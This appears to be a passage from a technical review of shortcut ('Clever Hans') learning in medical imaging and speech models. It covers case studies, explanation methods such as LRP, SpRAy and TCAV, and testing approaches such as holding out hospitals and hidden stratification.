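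Badgeley and colleagues also applied the matching test to a hip-fracture model that Gale and colleagues had built in Australia. Its AUC was 0.99 with both random selection and full matching. The test was easier to pass because there were fewer recorded variables to match on, but a score that high leaves little doubt that the model detects fractures. Gale's team had about twice as many training scans as the Mount Sinai team, a fracture rate of 12% instead of 3%, and partly hand-checked labels. They also cropped each image to the hip and kept it at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, while the Mount Sinai team shrank the whole X-ray to 299 by 299. At that size, some fractures may no longer be visible, and the scanner and the patient's age may be among the best clues left. If so, shrinking the images was at least partly responsible for the Mount Sinai model's failure.

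### COVID-19 and the two collections

Many early COVID-19 models took their positive X-rays from one collection and their negative ones from another, so any systematic difference between the collections predicted the disease perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a dataset of this kind from 408 positive scans, gathered from scientific papers and websites, and 112,120 negative scans from NIH. They built a second dataset from scans from in and around Valencia, Spain, expecting less confounding because all the scans came from one region, but the negatives still came from a single hospital and the positives from several.

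Networks trained on either dataset did well on new scans from the same dataset and badly on scans from the other. For the first dataset, predictive performance fell by half.

DeGrave and colleagues tested whether something other than a shortcut could explain the gap. Scans in scientific papers probably show clear signs of COVID-19, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and a patient can test positive with clear lungs. The researchers therefore relabelled the Spanish scans, counting one as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease. The gap remained, so the different definitions of a positive scan were not the main cause.

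Attribution maps highlighted the markers that distinguish the body's left side from its right, so DeGrave and colleagues swapped these markers between a positive and a negative scan. In the pair they published, the model's odds of COVID-19 rose roughly a millionfold for the negative scan and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, none lowered the positive scan's odds by more, and only four raised the negative scan's odds by more. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to be in the positive scans, also raised the odds.

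Some of these cues are also present at other hospitals. In both datasets, networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction in which the X-rays passed through the chest. If men tested positive more often in both places, a model could improve its predictions by recognising men and would still pass external validation. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. They did not measure how much of the half of performance that carried over to the other hospitals depended on cues like these, so the size of that minority is unknown.

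Later work suggests that how a dataset is assembled strongly affects which shortcuts it contains. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one kind of shortcut, such as a difference in sharpness. They detected sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an open dataset assembled by computer scientists, but none in three datasets curated by medical professionals. One of the three, BIMCV, was the source of DeGrave's Spanish positives. The two results are compatible because DeGrave and colleagues had combined those scans with negatives from elsewhere, and because a network that detects blur won't detect a marker.

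A review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable X-ray and CT models, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as a major reason.

### Cues that a doctor's suspicion leaves behind

A side marker appears on the image regardless of what the doctor suspects, but other cues, such as a chest drain in a patient with a collapsed lung, appear only because someone already suspected or treated the disease.

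The gentian violet ink that doctors use to mark suspicious spots can mislead a melanoma classifier. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested a classifier on three sets of images, each showing 130 pigmented lesions. Unlike networks that researchers built for their own experiments, this classifier already had approval as a medical device in Europe. The ink raised the scores of harmless moles, so the classifier wrongly flagged more of them as melanoma and its specificity fell significantly, according to Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis* (2019).

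Whether ink markings mislead a model depends on which lesions are in its data. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* reports on a network meant to distinguish melanomas that have spread into deeper skin from those that haven't. Its developers kept images with ink markings because every lesion needed surgery, so the ink could not be used to distinguish harmless moles from cancers. They saw a theoretical risk that doctors outline thicker, more suspicious melanomas more often, in which case the ink would still be informative.

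Hospital records contain the same kind of cue. The kidney-injury models, for example, relied on the timing of blood tests. Badgeley and colleagues cite an analysis by Agniel and colleagues, which found that for 68% of the laboratory tests associated with patients' deaths, the time of the order predicted death better than the result did. In the hip-fracture data, the hospital variables alone predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for the image model, and adding the image didn't improve the prediction.

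Medical records store the time of a test and its result in separate columns, so Agniel and colleagues could fit one model to each and compare them. X-rays can't be separated this way because the bone and the scanner both affect the same pixels.

Doctors in different places have similar habits, so a model that relies on cues from those habits can pass external validation. Zech and colleagues point out that a pneumonia model could learn to give higher scores to portable X-rays, which doctors order for patients too ill to move. Such a model might do well at every hospital and still be of little clinical use.

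### Silence in speech recordings

Researchers have also trained models to detect illness from recorded speech. On the Pitt corpus, a set of recordings used in Alzheimer's research, Liu and colleagues reached nearly 100% accuracy using only the silent parts. In *All I Hear is Noise?*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) looked for the same effect in five other widely used datasets. They trained one type of classifier on the full recordings, on the first second only, and on the stretches where software detected no speech. In most of the datasets, the first second seldom contains the participant's voice.

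The scores below are weighted F1 scores for the raw audio. For each class, F1 combines the share of the model's positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. The weighted score averages the F1 scores of all classes in proportion to their size, and a perfect score is 1. The inputs came from wav2vec 2.0, a large pretrained speech model.

| Dataset | What the classifier predicts | Full recording | First second | Silence |
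|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria (impaired speech muscles) | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Depression | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Neurovoz | Parkinson's disease | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| UCLASS | Place of recording | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

The datasets differ in how well they support Jouaiti and Ma's view that the problem is broad. In the depression data, 66 of the 275 participants are depressed, and a rule that called nobody depressed would score about 0.66 on a test group with the same mix. A score of 0.74 is not far above that, whether or not the recording contains speech. In both Parkinson's disease datasets, the classifier scored lower on silence than on the full recordings, as it should if it relied on the voice. The 0.72 for the first second in Neurovoz is not suspicious, because 90% of those recordings contain speech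 by then. UCLASS includes only people who stutter, so its result shows that a room leaves a trace in the sound but is not evidence about diagnosis.

The dysarthria result is the most striking, but the test used only about a fifth of TORGO's 15 speakers, or roughly three people. Dysarthria can also affect breathing, so a pause between words may contain real signs of the illness. However, the features that mattered most were related to loudness, which depends on how far the speaker sits from the microphone. Jouaiti and Ma evened out the volume of the recordings and trained again. The score for silence was 0.92, no lower than before, so either loudness was not the cue or there were others.

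Training on silence shows that silence contains useful information, but not that a classifier trained on whole recordings uses it. Jouaiti and Ma don't claim that all of the performance comes from confounders. They came closer to showing that classifiers use this information by training on the first second and testing on full recordings. The scores were between 0.65 and 0.84, which they consider comparable to the scores from training on the full audio. Whatever the classifiers learned from that second seems to be present throughout the recording.

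### Larger and pretrained models

A pretrained model learns first from a large general collection and then from a smaller set of labelled medical cases. The networks of Zech, Badgeley and DeGrave all relied on shortcuts despite being pretrained on ImageNet, although good general features might have been expected to reduce a model's need for cues such as a metal token. Jouaiti and Ma also cite work by Haynes and colleagues, who found that some pretrained models performed just as well on COVID-19 X-rays when the lungs were covered.

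A smaller model does not necessarily help either. DeGrave and colleagues compared their main network with an older one trained from scratch and with a logistic regression on fixed, pretrained features. The gap between the two datasets was no smaller for either model. This makes sense if the labelled data causes the gap. Pretraining changes the features a model starts with, but if every positive scan in the labelled data comes from one collection, a model with better features can still use the collection to predict the label.

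Cajas and colleagues examined seven pretrained image models on one chest X-ray dataset and four on another. A pretrained model turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which developers can use for many tasks. The researchers applied 13 methods for detecting whether the embeddings reveal a patient's sex, age or race, and found some evidence for all three in every model. Three of the methods also gave a positive result every time on data with nothing to find, which weakens this evidence. Of the other ten methods, between three and five flagged sex in the first dataset, and two or three did in the second.

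A good description of a chest X-ray would likely include the patient's sex, since the image shows it. To establish a shortcut, researchers would have to show that a diagnosis based on the embedding depends on sex when it shouldn't. Pretraining can let a problem spread further, because many diagnostic tools may use the same embedding.

None of these studies varied a model's size over a wide range while holding the medical data fixed. Zech and colleagues used a network with about seven million weights, which is tiny by current standards. Pretraining has not removed the problem, but it is not yet known whether scale has reduced it.

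### How common the error is

The researchers in these cases mostly looked where they expected to find errors. DeGrave and colleagues built datasets in a way they describe as close to the worst case, and Jouaiti and Ma began with the Pitt result. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (Pathak, Gupta and Jain, 2026) calls the effect prevalent in several fields, including medical imaging. Cases found this way show that the error is possible and recurs in X-rays, skin images and speech, but they can't establish how prevalent it is.

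Some models and datasets in the same studies passed, including Gale's fracture model. The three COVID-19 datasets curated by medical professionals had no sharpness or contrast shortcut. Zech and colleagues made five comparisons between familiar and new hospitals, and the AUC was significantly lower at the new hospitals in three. The other two comparisons used the Indiana scans, which had 39 cases of pneumonia and may have been too few to detect a drop.

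The true rate of Clever Hans errors could be lower than the published cases suggest, because sound models make less interesting papers. It could also be higher, because some shortcuts pass every test researchers think to run. To estimate the rate, researchers would need to test a random sample of models in clinical use for several kinds of cue.

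## Finding wrong reasons with explanation methods

Cropping out a metal token or matching patients by scanner exposes a shortcut only if someone already suspects the token or the scanner. Explanation methods are supposed to suggest what to test. The post hoc methods below indicate which parts of an input mattered to a prediction, whether a particular concept mattered, or what change would have produced a different prediction.

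### Dividing a prediction among the pixels

A simple way to make an attribution map is to compute the gradient, which is how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. The gradient doesn't quite show what produced the output. When Lapuschkin and colleagues computed gradients for a network that played the video game Breakout, the highest values were around the ball rather than on it. These values marked where the ball would have to be to change the output most.

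They preferred layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which treats the output as a total to divide among the inputs. The calculation runs backwards through the network. Each unit $j$ has some relevance $R_j$ and passes it to the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of unit $i$ to unit $j$, usually its activation times the weight of the connection. Each unit passes on exactly what it received, so the pixel scores add up to the output, $\sum_p R_p=f(x)$, a property called conservation.

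A tiny network might score scans for pneumonia from two inputs, a shadow on the lung and a marker, each 1 if present and 0 if absent. One hidden unit computes the shadow plus three times the marker, and another computes the shadow plus the marker. The output is the first unit plus twice the second. For a scan with both features, the hidden units are 4 and 2, so the output is 4 + 2 × 2 = 8.

Each hidden unit contributed 4 of the 8, so each receives a relevance of 4. The first unit got a quarter of its value from the shadow and the rest from the marker, so it passes 1 back to the shadow and 3 to the marker. The second passes 2 back to each. The shadow ends up with 3 and the marker with 5, which add up to 8.

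A second network has one hidden unit, which computes three times the shadow plus five times the marker minus 7, and returns zero if the result is negative. The output is eight times this unit. For a scan with both features, the unit is 1 and the output is again 8. The rule above ignores the constant and divides relevance only among the inputs, so the shadow gets 3 and the marker 5, the same map as before. But if the shadow is missing, the first network still gives a score of 5 because the marker counts as evidence of pneumonia by itself, while the second gives 0 because it responds only to the combination. The map shows how much each input contributed, but not what the network computed from them.

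The map also depends on the choice of rule, so two people can make quite different maps of the same network. Under the unmodified rule, a unit with contributions of 10 and −9 passes back relevance of 10 and −9 for every 1 it receives, and these numbers grow without limit as the contributions come closer to cancelling. Lapuschkin and colleagues list several modified rules. One shares relevance only among the positive contributions, which here would give 1 and 0.

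### From one map to a whole collection

Lapuschkin and colleagues used maps like these to discover that the horse classifier relied on a source tag. They were comparing the classifier, which used an older technique called Fisher vectors to summarise local patterns in an image, with a neural network. Both were tested on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. On horses, the two had almost the same average precision (80.5% for the older classifier and 81.6% for the network), which measures how well a model ranks pictures with horses above those without. But the network's maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the older classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, where some pictures had the tag. Apparently nobody had noticed this before, although the collection had been a popular benchmark for years.

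The maps only raised the suspicion; cutting out the tag and pasting it onto the Ferrari confirmed it. Removing the tag also removed the relevance in that corner of the map and left the rest unchanged. The older classifier also recognised boats by the water at the bottom of the picture. In its maps, the boats themselves appeared as evidence against "boat" when they hid the water, and it classified a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane.

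Looking at maps one at a time is slow and can miss such cues by chance. About a fifth of the horse pictures had the tag, so someone who looked at ten random horse maps would have an 11% chance of seeing none with a tag. If an artefact were on 2% of the pictures, a developer who looked at 50 maps would have a 36% chance of missing it, and would have to look at that many for every class.

Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) sorts the maps into groups so that people need to look at only a few from each. Lapuschkin and colleagues compute a map for every picture in a class and shrink each one to a grid of 20 by 20. They then link each map to the maps most similar to it. Let $w_{ij}$ be 1 if maps $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 otherwise, let $W$ be the table of these values, and let $D$ be a diagonal table with each map's number of links. The graph Laplacian is

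$$L=D-W$$

and the number of its eigenvalues that equal zero is the number of groups with no links between them. Suppose there are five maps. Three highlight the horse and are all linked to one another, and two highlight the tag and are linked to each other. Then

$$L=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1&-1&0&0\\-1&2&-1&0&0\\-1&-1&2&0&0\\0&0&0&1&-1\\0&0&0&-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2, 3 and 3, with one zero for each group. The eigenvectors for the zeros have the same value for every map in a group, so an ordinary clustering algorithm can recover the groups from them.

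Real groups are rarely so separate. If a weak link of weight 0.1 joined a horse map to a tag map, the second eigenvalue would rise from 0 to about 0.08, still far below the third, at about 2. A jump like this, called an eigengap, indicates how many groups there are. In practice, the researchers use a rescaled version of $L$ to compare classes of different sizes. They then look at examples from each group and decide whether the model had a good reason for its predictions. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) describes an extension for larger collections, which uses the eigenvectors to draw a two-dimensional plot that people can inspect.

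For the horse classifier, SpRAy produced four groups of maps. One group highlighted a horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two highlighted the tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide ones. When Lapuschkin and colleagues applied the same procedure to the photographs themselves, or to the neural network's maps, they got a single group, so the tagged photographs stand out only in how the older classifier used them.

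The researchers already knew about the tag, so the aeroplane pictures are a better test of SpRAy. The neural network needed square inputs, so its developers had padded the photographs by copying the edge pixels outwards. Pictures of aeroplanes often have plain sky at the top and bottom, so the padding added strips of uniform blue. SpRAy separated out a small group of maps that highlighted these strips. The researchers had missed this pattern when they went through the maps for all 20 classes by hand.

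They tested the suspicion by filling the strips in other ways. Random noise lowered the aeroplane score most. Sky blue lowered it much less than random plain colours did, and it raised the score of pictures without any aeroplane. Most of the relevance fell on the aeroplanes themselves, so the strips were not the network's main evidence. Still, the network that did not use the horse tag had learned another misleading cue, which its developers had introduced while preparing the data.

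SpRAy compares maps position by position, so it probably works best for cues that stay in one place. Delzer and Bender (2026) report in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that SpRAy works poorly with complex features and with groups of very few images.

### Concepts and counterfactuals

A map that highlights a dog's coat doesn't show whether the coat's colour, texture or length mattered. Researchers can test these possibilities one at a time with concept activation vectors. They pick a concept, such as "striped", collect images with and without it, and record the activations of one hidden layer as the network processes each image. They then train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept vector $v$ is the unit vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped images.

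Let $h(x)$ be the layer's activations for an image $x$, and let $g_k$ be the rest of the network's calculation, which turns those activations into a score for class $k$. The network's sensitivity to the concept is

$$S_k(x)=\nabla g_k\big(h(x)\big)\cdot v$$

The sensitivity is the rate at which the score rises as the activations move towards the concept. In the first of the two tiny networks, adding a marker raises the hidden units by 3 and 1. If the linear classifier finds that direction, then $v=(3,1)/\sqrt{10}$. The output is the first unit plus twice the second, so the gradient is $(1,2)$ and the sensitivity is $5/\sqrt{10}$, or about 1.58. This is positive, so the marker raises the pneumonia score.

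TCAV (Kim et al., 2018) tests a concept by reporting the share of images in a class for which the class score's sensitivity to that concept is positive. The share doesn't depend on the size of the effect, so a concept that barely matters can still score 100% if its effect is positive for every image. A bigger limitation for finding Clever Hans errors is that someone must first name the concept and collect examples of it.

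A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to the input that flips the prediction. If $\hat y(x)$ is the predicted class and $d$ measures the distance between two inputs, the search is for

$$\min_{x'}\;d(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad\hat y(x')\neq\hat y(x)$$

Suppose the two tiny networks report pneumonia when the score is above 4. In the first, removing the shadow leaves a score of 5, so the network still reports pneumonia, while removing the marker leaves a score of 3 and flips the prediction. In the second, removing either feature flips the prediction. Counterfactuals can therefore distinguish two networks that have identical maps.

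Useful counterfactuals are harder to find for photographs and scans, because changes too small for people to see can flip a neural network's prediction. The smallest change that flips it may therefore explain nothing to a person. Methods for images try to keep the altered picture realistic, and people then compare it with the original to work out which feature made the difference, as Delzer and Bender describe. The Ferrari with the pasted tag and DeGrave's swapped X-ray markers were also counterfactuals of a kind, but there the researchers chose the edit themselves and then checked whether the prediction changed.

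### A test with planted artefacts

Published examples of explanation methods are mostly successes, because researchers can't write about a cue they never found. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, avoided this problem by planting the cues themselves. They imagine an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag. They ask whether an explanation method could reveal this reliance.

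They used hand X-rays (to estimate the patient's stage of bone growth), knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images of a single class. To check that the models relied on the artefact, they added it to images that a model had not placed in the affected class and counted how often the prediction switched to that class. A model counted as faulty if this happened more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it happened less than 10% of the time for every artefact and every class.

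Four of the tested methods produce attribution maps, and all four start from the gradient. The researchers compared each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, using a similarity score that is almost 0 for random images and 1 for identical images. They count 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and anything above 0.75 as high. In the table, the first number in each pair is for a faulty model and the second is for a sound model shown the same kind of tagged image.

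| Method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The maps highlight the tag for sound models as well as faulty ones, so a highlighted tag is very weak evidence that a model used it. Results from the faulty models alone would make the methods look successful. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient matched the tag more closely for the model that ignored it than for the model that used it. The tag's sharp edges and high contrast may be enough to produce high scores.

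None of the attribution methods reliably showed that the faulty models depended on the blurred background, even though the researchers knew what to look for.

They also considered an engineer who sees only images without the artefact, and compared faulty and sound models' maps for these images. If the maps were very similar, the engineer could not use them to notice the fault. For the tag, the similarity was 0.64 to 0.75 for Guided Backprop and 0.32 to 0.42 for the other three methods. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal an unknown artefact. The lower figures are hard to interpret, though. They are weak similarities on the researchers' own scale, so the maps did differ, but maps from two separately trained networks may differ even if neither is faulty.

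When the researchers tested the tag or the stripes as a concept, TCAV distinguished faulty models from sound ones with fewer false alarms than the maps. It performed poorly on blur. When they tested only medically meaningful concepts, as an engineer who didn't suspect a particular flaw would, they couldn't tell the faulty models from the sound ones.

The last method ranks the training images by their influence on a prediction. When the model was faulty, more of the top-ranked images for a test image with the artefact also had the artefact, including when it was blur. To find the fault this way, an engineer would have to pick such a test image and notice what the top-ranked images had in common.

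Adebayo and colleagues also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. The participants saw the output of a dog-breed classifier and rated, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), whether they would recommend using it. The researchers told only some participants about possible misleading cues. Some participants also saw explanations, and a control group saw only the predictions.

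Among people who had not been told about the possible cues, the control group gave both the sound and the faulty model a median rating of 4. People shown SmoothGrad maps or TCAV scores gave the sound model a median of 4 and the faulty one a median of 3, while those shown influential training images gave both a median of 3. SmoothGrad and TCAV may therefore have made people slightly more doubtful of the faulty model, but 3 is the middle of the scale, not a rejection. Among people who knew about the possible cues, only those with TCAV scores rejected the faulty model, with a median of 2. Those with SmoothGrad maps still gave it a median of 3.

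The experiment did not include LRP or SpRAy, and all the models worked on images. Experts with more time might also do better. But people who had maps and knew there might be a misleading cue still didn't reject the faulty classifier, which is a serious problem for the common practice of showing a few maps as evidence that a model is sound.

### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) that the explanations may contain the information even if people can't read it. They replaced the human judge with a classifier. For each artefact, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't. Using explanations from 70 networks of each kind, they trained the classifier to tell which kind an explanation came from. The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from the remaining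 60 networks, where 0.5 is chance.

The idea comes from information theory. A perfect classifier's average loss, measured in bits, would be

$$\ell=1-D_{\mathrm{JS}}(E_0,E_1)$$

where $E_0$ and $E_1$ are the distributions of explanations from sound and faulty networks, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. Real classifiers usually weren't good enough for the loss to be a reliable estimate, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

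The experiments used two collections of simple computer-generated shapes. The artefact was a small square, a stripe, or noise over the whole image. When the classifier used attribution maps to identify faulty networks, its accuracy was between 98.7% and 100% on one collection and between 72% and 83% on the other. Its accuracy was between 68% and 89% over the two collections when it used influential training images, and between 57% and 74% when it used a method that extracts concepts.

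Most surprisingly, on the first collection, the classifier was still right at least 98% of the time for images that had no artefact and did not belong to the affected class. The maps for these images showed nothing a person would recognise as a clue. Learning the shortcut for one class had apparently changed how the networks processed the other classes.

Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the similarity scores that Adebayo and colleagues used. They made fake explanations from pure noise and compared them with ideal ones. On the measure for known artefacts, the noise scored 0.965 and the ideal maps 1.000, so a useless method looked almost perfect. The trained classifier's accuracy was 0.51 for the noise and 0.82 for the ideal maps. These results support their complaint that the earlier scores are hard to interpret. The criticism doesn't affect the experiment with 200 people, which didn't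 use those scores.

The reply does not give developers a way to find unknown cues either. The classifier recognised other networks that relied on a stripe, but to train it Cardozo and colleagues needed 70 networks that they knew relied on one. A developer who could build such a set would already suspect the stripe, and could test for it with much less work by adding a stripe to some images and checking whether the predictions changed. The two papers are compatible, because the explanations in Cardozo's experiments contained evidence of the shortcut, while people who saw explanations in Adebayo's mostly failed to act on it.

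### Confirming a suspicion and discovering a cue

Adebayo and colleagues advise developers who already suspect a cue to make maps for images that contain it, and for the class it goes with. If the map doesn't highlight a visible cue, the model is less likely to be relying on it. If the map does highlight the cue, this could be a false alarm like those in the table, which is a reason to remove the cue from some images and add it to others, as Lapuschkin and DeGrave did.

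Developers who don't already suspect an error don't know which images, class or part of the map to check. They also have to recognise an error when they see it. This is easy when the map highlights a source tag in a picture of a horse, but a highlighted shoulder on a chest X-ray might be a shortcut, a side effect of the method or a sign of disease that the developer doesn't know about.

People have still discovered unknown cues with attribution maps. Lapuschkin and colleagues found the tag and the blue strips this way, and DeGrave and colleagues found the side markers on COVID-19 scans. In all three cases, the cue was visible in the images the researchers were examining. Lapuschkin and colleagues also had a second model for comparison, which made the horse classifier's maps look odd.

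An engineer who sees only images without the artefact is in a worse position. This is a realistic situation for a hospital that buys a finished model and tests it on its own scans, but less so for the developers, who have the training images and can make an explanation map for each one. It would be sensible for developers to run something like SpRAy over the training data before they hand over the model, and for hospitals to rely on other tests.

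None of this helps much when the model relies on blur. Even a perfect map would highlight the blurred background, and most people would conclude that the model was using the scenery.

### Explanations in terms of a dictionary

The sharpness of a background and the objects in it occupy the same pixels, so no map of pixels can separate them. Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, divide the prediction among patterns instead. Their method, DictXAI, starts from a dictionary of patterns $d_1,\dots,d_K$, such as short strokes at various angles. It describes each input $x$ as a sum of a few of them by choosing weights $\alpha_j$ to minimise

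$$\frac12\Big\|\sum_{j=1}^{K}\alpha_j d_j-x\Big\|^2+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{K}|\alpha_j|$$

The first term keeps the description accurate. The second pushes most weights to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Whatever the patterns fail to capture goes into a remainder, so the sum equals the original input exactly and the model's prediction stays the same. An attribution method then gives each pattern a score. The simplest is to subtract the pattern and see how far the output falls:

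$$R_j=f(x)-f(x-\alpha_j d_j)$$

Heart tracings show what a dictionary of waveforms can add to an LRP map. The QRS complex is the sharp spike in each heartbeat, and its width reflects how long the electrical signal takes to spread through the heart's main pumping chambers. Schnake and colleagues used 104,212 recordings to train and test a network that distinguished narrow complexes (at most 85 milliseconds) from wide ones (at least 105) with 95% accuracy. LRP highlighted the tall parts of the signal, where the QRS complex is, but a network that measured the spike's height instead of its width might well produce a similar map. An explanation using a dictionary of 300,000 waveforms, including spikes of different widths, indicated that the network relied mainly on detecting wide complexes, which is much closer to what a cardiologist would want to know.

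Schnake and colleagues also tested the method on Clever Hans errors. They added a watermark to every handwritten 6 in a training set and learned a dictionary of patterns from the contaminated images. They then removed the patterns most closely associated with the watermark, trained a new network on the cleaned images, and tested it on digits where the watermark was equally common in every class. They did this for three kinds of watermark. At best, the new networks came within 0.7 percentage points of networks trained on clean data, after removing between 1.0% and 5.8% of the patterns. Other methods, which removed pixels, patches or waves, did worse.

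This experiment tests only the removal of a cue, because the researchers supplied the watermark's location. They ranked the patterns by how much each pattern's map overlapped with a mask drawn over the watermark, as a stand-in for a human reviewer who had already spotted the problem. They also tried removing different amounts and reported the best result. A developer without a test set like theirs wouldn't know how much to remove.

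Whether the method can reveal an unknown cue depends on the dictionary. In their comparison with other methods, Schnake and colleagues don't credit hand-made dictionaries with discovering new concepts. The waveforms for heart tracings have known meanings, but a cue that doesn't resemble any of them would end up in the remainder or be spread over unrelated patterns. A dictionary learned from the data can include patterns nobody thought of, such as a piece of a watermark. These patterns have no labels, so someone still has to look at the high-scoring ones and realise that one of them doesn't belong in a picture of a 6.

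## Finding failures by testing and monitoring

A hospital that buys a finished model may not have access to its weights, which many explanation methods require. The hospital can still choose which cases to run the model on and compare the outputs with what doctors find. It can run these tests before and after it starts using the model, and they can expose a shortcut without showing how the model works.

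### What to hold out

A test can expose a shortcut only if the link between the cue and the label differs between the training and test data, so the way developers split their data matters. If they choose test images at random, images of the same patient can end up in both sets, and a model can score well by recognising the patient. *More slices, less truth*, a paper on classifying magnetic resonance images, reports that accuracy is usually above 95% for models tested on random images and 60% to 90% for models tested on new patients. These figures come from different papers on different tasks, so the overlap of patients may not explain the whole gap.

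To remove a hospital's trace from the test set, developers have to hold out whole hospitals, not just whole patients. To expose a cue that depends on staff habits, they may have to hold out a whole period. Suppose the invented clinic has a year of scans from before staff changed how they used the marker and a year from after. In the first year, the marker was on 90% of ill patients' scans and 10% of healthy patients' scans. In the second, staff put it on half of all scans. A model that relies on the marker is right for 70% of a random sample from both years, which makes it look mediocre but stable. If the developers train on the first year and test on each year separately, its accuracy is 90% in the first year and 50% in the second.

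Developers with data from several hospitals can hold out each hospital in turn, training the model on the others and testing it on the one held out. Results at one new hospital are weak evidence of how the model will perform at another. *Chest radiographs and machine learning* recommends testing in different local populations and describing the mix of patients and diseases in both the training and the test data.

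### Removing or swapping part of the input

Editing the input is a more direct test, because the patient and the disease stay the same. Pfungst did this with blinders, and DeGrave and colleagues did it with the side markers on X-rays. But the edit itself can distort the model's output, as Pathak and colleagues warn. If a tester covers a metal token with a black rectangle, and no training image contained such a rectangle, the score may fall because of the rectangle. The tester can cover an equally large area elsewhere on the scan and compare the scores. Swapping in the same region from another real scan avoids the rectangle, though the edges of the patch may still look odd.

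A model may still rely on a cue even if removing that cue doesn't change its prediction. For example, a model might report pneumonia if a scan has a token, inverted colours or both. If a department's scans have both, removing only the token or correcting only the colours would leave the prediction unchanged, because the other cue is still there. Testers therefore need to remove cues in combination, and ten suspected cues already make 45 pairs to try.

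### Weak groups behind a good average

Testers can also compare a model's performance across groups of patients without altering the images. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) did this in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. Hidden stratification means that a class contains distinct, unlabelled subsets, so a model can score well overall but perform poorly on one of them.

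Their most worrying example is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that is visible on the X-ray. A radiologist reviewed the errors of a network trained on the NIH chest X-rays, noticed that many of the cases it missed had no drain, and then labelled the test scans for drains. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and only 0.77 for cases without one. Its positive predictions were correct 90% of the time for scans with a drain and 60% of the time for scans without one.

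About 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain, so these cases dominated the overall score. The model was least useful in those cases, because doctors had already found and treated the pneumothorax, which can be fatal if left untreated.

The gap is consistent with the model relying on the drain but doesn't prove it, because patients with drains may differ from the others in ways that also make the disease easier to see. Erasing the drain from the same scans would be a stronger test.

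Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also found groups of images on which models performed poorly for reasons other than a shortcut, so a developer who finds such a group still has to work out the cause. The Australian hip-fracture model that passed Badgeley's matching test found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. These made up 6% of all fractures and roughly a third of those the model missed. In a collection of limb X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal", a network's AUC was 0.98 for images with metal hardware and 0.76 for those with degenerative joint disease. The network had learned from poor labels, which marked only 60% of the degenerative cases as abnormal.

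Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to find such groups. First, experts can list the important subsets in advance and label the test data accordingly, but they may leave one out, and new treatments can make the list obsolete. Second, a specialist can look through the model's errors for a pattern, which is how the radiologist found the drains, but may overlook a rare pattern. Third, an algorithm can search for the groups.

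Listing subsets in advance is the most systematic approach, but testers may lack the information to do it. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* points out that they need records of things like the scanner and the patient's background. Even those records may miss clinically relevant failures, which don't always match the data developers have (*Beyond Metadata*, 2026). The NIH collection, for example, had no label for chest drains until someone suspected that models were relying on them.

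Small groups also give imprecise results. A hospital with 50 pneumothoraces might have ten without a drain. If the model missed four of those ten, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate would run from 12% to 74%.

### Automatic slice discovery

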